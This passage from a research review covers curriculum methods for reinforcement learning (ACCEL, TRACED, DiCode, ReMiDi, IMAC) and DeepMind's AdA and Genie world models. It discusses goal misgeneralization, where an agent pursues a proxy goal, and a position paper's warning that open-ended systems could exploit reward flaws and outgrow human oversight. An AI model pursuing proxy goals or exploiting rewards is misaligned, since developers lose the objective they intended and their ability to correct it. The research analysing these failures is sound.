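Later researchers have both compared their methods with ACCEL and built on it. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's loop but changes how it scores levels, adding two terms to positive value loss. The first is the error of a separate model that learns to predict what the student will observe next. The second, co-learnability, is the average drop in the scores of the levels replayed in the next round, so it is high for a level if training on that level seems to help with others.

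| Method | Mazes, 10,000 updates | Mazes, 20,000 updates | Walker, 10,000 updates | Walker, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% | 6.1 | −1.9 |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 49.7 | 62.7 |
| TRACED | 66% | – | 90.0 | – |

TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than ACCEL did after 20,000, and each update took only about 6% longer. On the 51-by-51 mazes, TRACED solved 27% and ACCEL solved 20% after twice the training, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from adding the prediction error. In a separate set of maze runs, ACCEL scored 49%. Adding the prediction error alone raised this to 65%, adding co-learnability alone lowered it to 40%, and adding both raised it to 70%.

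Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that the prediction error brings the score closer to true regret, but it only puts an upper limit on the missing part of regret, which may be much smaller. For example, a student that plays perfectly in front of a randomly flickering background has no regret, yet the prediction error stays high. The case for the new score therefore also rests on experiments.

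In the rerun by Cho and colleagues, ACCEL still clearly beat Robust PLR on the walker, but its lead in the mazes had disappeared by 20,000 updates. ACCEL also scored far below its original results. Cho and colleagues used fewer parallel copies of the environment, 16 instead of 32 in mazes, so each update used less data. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because even with 32 copies, ACCEL solved only 54% after 10,000 updates, against 79% in the original experiments. Their student's network also had a different memory component, which matters when the student sees only a small part of the maze. ACCEL's advantage in mazes seems to depend on details of the student as well as on the levels.

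### Levels written as code

Making levels by small edits requires that a small change to a level's description produce a similar level. Craftax, a survival game with mining, crafting and combat, normally builds each world from a random seed, and changing the seed by one gives an unrelated world. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully drew on ACCEL's idea of deriving new levels from old ones, but had a language model write each level as a program. The program can change the map, the student's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.

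DiCode looks for a parent level that the student solves at least half the time but whose existing offspring the student solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability, which it uses in place of estimated regret. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, describes a new level, and then writes its code. In one case, after the student had mastered a level that provided workstations and materials, the model wrote an offspring level without them and with a more demanding goal.

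After two billion steps, DiCode's students averaged a return of 48.6 on unseen Craftax worlds. The best baseline, ordinary training with no curriculum, reached 41.6. DiCode's students defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of episodes, while every baseline scored 0%. When the researchers chose parents at random, the average return fell only to 46.4, but success against those two enemies fell below 1%. When the model could set only a level's goal, the return was 42.8. When it received no information about the parent or the student, the return was 41.1, no better than ordinary training.

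These results do not show that writing levels as code works better than making small edits, because the researchers did not test ACCEL. Robust PLR and the other curriculum baselines could only choose among random seeds, while DiCode could also give the student better equipment or weaker enemies. DiCode's students also spent a fifth of their training on the target game itself. Learnability has a weakness too, because a level that the student wins half the time by pure luck keeps the highest possible score however long the student trains. A developer must also write an interface for each new game, and the model can only use it to rearrange the game's existing mechanics, not to invent new ones.

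## From training levels to open-ended learning and robust agents

Some researchers count better performance on unseen levels as progress on safety. In its note on *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, calls transfer to unknown environments "an invaluable asset to safety". The center also says UED gives developers more control over the resulting policy by letting them control the training distribution.

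The minimax regret guarantee only limits how far the student can fall short of the best possible return on any level that the free parameters can describe, measured by the developer's reward. If that limit is high, the guarantee is weak for most levels. It also doesn't protect against a wrong reward, which would make the student robustly good at a task the developer didn't intend.

### When no policy can remove the regret

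The worst-case regret can reach zero only if a single policy can play every level perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied what happens when no such policy exists. Their main example mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, where the student must choose between two arms without seeing which one holds the goal. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The safest policy is to guess at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 on every T-maze. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9.

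A student that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze therefore already has a minimax regret policy. A teacher with access to the true regret will keep supplying T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to play the game in rounds. The first round is the usual minimax regret game. The second fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher used, removes those levels, and plays the game again on the rest. In the example, the student keeps guessing in T-mazes while it learns to solve ordinary mazes. This repeats until no levels remain. They prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a series of level buffers. It fills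 the first buffer using Robust PLR, then excludes any level from later buffers if the student could not tell it apart from earlier ones.

They compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR, giving both methods the exact regret. In one game, the student had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the teacher could show or hide the answer. The reward was ten times higher when the answer was hidden, so those levels had the most regret, and Robust PLR trained almost entirely on them. On those levels, both methods' students found the right lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly and Robust PLR's failed, although both had minimax regret policies. In a robotics test, the teacher could either disturb a robot's movements or require an action that the robot had no way of knowing. When a four-legged robot walked undisturbed, ReMiDi's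 students scored 257 and Robust PLR's scored −50.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain regret that no policy can remove, and they note that such regret has seldom caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing methods measure regret imperfectly, so better estimates could make the problem worse. Learnability does not avoid the problem, because it also favours levels that the student wins by luck. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

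### Learning the wrong goal

A student can also fail on a new level because it uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, happens when an agent has learned to pursue a proxy goal that earned reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner in training, the mouse may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

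Suppose that the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes and that returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so ordinary training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum could produce this mouse. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, and missing it lowers the return by at least 0.8 each time, the mouse's average return will be at least 0.72 below the best possible.

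The first theorem generalizes this. Let α be the share of training levels on which some policy that is perfect for the proxy loses more than C of the true return, and let β be the share of such levels after deployment. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also achieves the true goal. If any policy within ε of the best average return in training counts as acceptable, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether a student learns it depends on the training process.

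The second theorem, on minimax regret, shows that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the student can see the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture. The corner-running mouse does not qualify, because it has a regret of at least 0.8 on every level where the cheese has moved. If the student sees only part of the level, the bound must allow for regret that no policy can remove. The bound also loosens in proportion to the gap between the highest regret and the regret the teacher finds.

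Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared domain randomization with regret-based UED in grid worlds where levels that separate the two goals were rare. Students trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy. The regret-based methods were more robust. They sometimes failed too, but the more advanced ones failed less often.

Poor estimates of regret could cause such failures. If the mouse never reaches the displaced cheese, neither MaxMC nor learnability will give that maze a high score, even though its regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability.

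Their theory also depends on a teacher that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct on them. No curriculum can help if the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner. If the developer rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, a regret-maximizing teacher will train it to get there from anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases.

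### AdA and the meaning of open-endedness

The range of possible levels therefore matters as much as the teacher. Parker-Holder co-authored Google DeepMind's work on AdA, the Adaptive Agent (2023), which applied level selection to a much richer space than mazes. AdA trained in XLand2, which *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes as a 3D environment with 25 billion task variants that combine different landscapes and games. Training favoured tasks with high learning potential, as in PLR. Over time AdA could handle a growing range of unfamiliar tasks, some immediately and others after a few attempts. The growth in its abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Increasing the size of either the agent or the set of tasks extended the range of tasks it could handle.

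Parker-Holder was also third author of this position paper. It argues that any artificial intelligence able to outdo all humans across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, and it defines the term with reference to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, levels or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t of them and predicts a later one, number T, with an error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

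- **Novelty:** however many artifacts the observer has studied, and whichever later one it tries to predict, a still later one will be harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** studying more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here E is the average over any randomness in the system. Learnability in this sense concerns the observer's predictions and differs from the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues give to levels.

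A television showing random static fails the first condition. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that nothing becomes harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second condition, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows them all.

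Hughes and colleagues give AdA, POET and the Go program AlphaGo as examples of open-ended systems. AdA qualifies because an observer keeps seeing new abilities, in an order that makes sense. POET qualifies because its mutations produce unfamiliar courses that still resemble their ancestors. AdA and POET qualify only for a limited time, because AdA's novelty fades after about a month and POET must level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its parameters allow.

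Regret alone meets neither condition. It directs training to solvable levels where the student is weak, whether or not they are new to anyone. If a student forgets one maze while it learns another, a regret-maximizing teacher can alternate between the two forever. If the student becomes perfect on every level, regret is zero everywhere and the teacher cannot use it to choose between levels. ACCEL's edits can lead to unfamiliar levels, but the method does not reward variety and cannot produce levels outside the space its parameters define.

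Wider spaces also bring safety problems, which Hughes and colleagues treat as part of designing an open-ended system. Such a system could create dangerous technology, and agents within it could misgeneralize their goals or exploit flaws in their rewards. Developers would find it hard to steer because it often lacks a clear objective and its output is unpredictable by design. If people could no longer understand what it makes, they could not oversee it, and by the paper's definition it would no longer be open-ended for them. Minimax regret offers limited help because its guarantee covers a fixed set of levels, while an open-ended system keeps adding new ones.

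### A curriculum inside a world model

A world model could widen the range of levels without anyone programming them. It learns from recordings to predict what follows an action, so it can serve as a simulator whose contents come from data instead of a list of parameters. Hughes and colleagues suggested combining such models with learned reward models to generate an open-ended curriculum.

*Imagined Autocurricula*, with Parker-Holder as last author, tests part of this idea on seven Procgen games. For each game, the researchers recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels, split equally among expert agents, agents about half as good, and random play. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. A second network predicted rewards and the end of an episode. The researchers then froze both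 networks and trained the student entirely in the simulation they produced.

A level in their method, IMAC, consists of a starting state from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. PLR curates the levels. Suppose the teacher draws a 12-step level that starts with the student in front of a gap. The world model generates 12 frames in response to the student's actions, and the second network supplies the rewards. If the student does better than it predicted, the level gets a high score and can enter the buffer.

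The IMAC paper cites the original PLR, but its pseudocode updates the policy only on data from the buffer, which is the rule that distinguishes Robust PLR. IMAC's score is similar to positive value loss, but it removes each negative prediction error before summing, whereas positive value loss sums the errors first and removes only negative totals. Random fluctuations in these errors that would cancel out in positive value loss can therefore raise a level's score in IMAC.

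The table shows average returns on unseen levels of the real games, over three training runs. The first column of results gives the best result from six methods that learn directly from the recordings, chosen separately for each game. The second gives results for a method that uses the world model with random starting states and lengths.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random levels | IMAC |
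|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The world model with random levels was hardly better than the best alternatives, so nearly all of IMAC's advantage came from the curriculum, which raised returns by 16% to 41% over random levels. Varying the episode length also helped. In Jumper, the return was 3.71 with a fixed length of 15 steps, 4.11 with random lengths, and 5.78 when PLR was added. In CoinRun, PLR began to favour longer episodes after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, which suggests that the curriculum became harder as the student improved.

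The researchers believe this is the first example of open-ended learning in a learned world model. The results show that a curriculum helps in this setting, but they do not show continual novelty. Every imagined episode starts from a recorded state and lasts at most 22 steps, and the frozen model learned from only 200 levels of the same game. The teacher cannot specify a wider gap or a new kind of enemy.

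Training in a learned simulator also weakens the link between regret and real performance. Any guarantee would apply to the imagined game, whose images and rewards may be wrong. If the reward network predicts a reward that the real game would not give, the student does better than expected and the level's score goes up. The curator could then keep replaying levels because of the model's mistakes. IMAC averages the predictions of ten reward networks, which may reduce such errors, but the teacher does not screen out levels on which the networks disagree. Students still improved on real levels, so any such errors did not outweigh the benefits in these games.

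### The Genie models

Parker-Holder's work on Genie aims at a much broader range of worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), from a project he led, presents the model as a way to generate "unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents". The model turns a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent can control by keyboard and mouse. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

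Eight months later, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) described the same purpose in *Genie 3*, writing that world models make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Genie 3 generates worlds from text in real time and keeps them largely consistent for several minutes. Users can change a running world by typing, for example to alter the weather or add a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter expected these changes to help agents learn to handle unexpected situations. At the press briefing, they described the model's advances as important steps towards artificial general intelligence, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. The summary of a later interview with them and their colleague Diego Rivas, on Google AI: Release Notes' *Project Genie*, describes world models as "an essential training ground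 for AI agents".

The demonstrations in the two announcements were more modest and used SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. In a Genie 2 world, SIMA opened a red or a blue door on request. In Genie 3 worlds, it pursued a set of goals, which the researchers described as a test of the worlds' compatibility with future agent training. The researchers did not report in either announcement that SIMA had learned from the experience, nor did they describe a teacher that chooses worlds by regret or any similar score. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could improve through its own play in newly generated Genie worlds.

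Genie 4 followed in October 2026, and Hadsell and colleagues name Parker-Holder as a core contributor. They still describe worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. In an early robotics experiment, a Gemini model writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text while the simulation runs. The experiment demonstrates planning in a simulated scene but does not train a robot.

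Genie 4's worlds are also short-lived. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, while Hadsell and colleagues give a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction. Objects can drift or change as a simulation goes on, and interactions between several agents remain difficult to model.

A regret-based teacher would also need a reward, which the Genie 3 announcement does not provide. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 does not receive the agent's goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions. A text prompt could specify a level, and another could edit it, much as ACCEL edits a maze. But without a separate, reliable way to judge success, the teacher could not compute the student's return or its regret.
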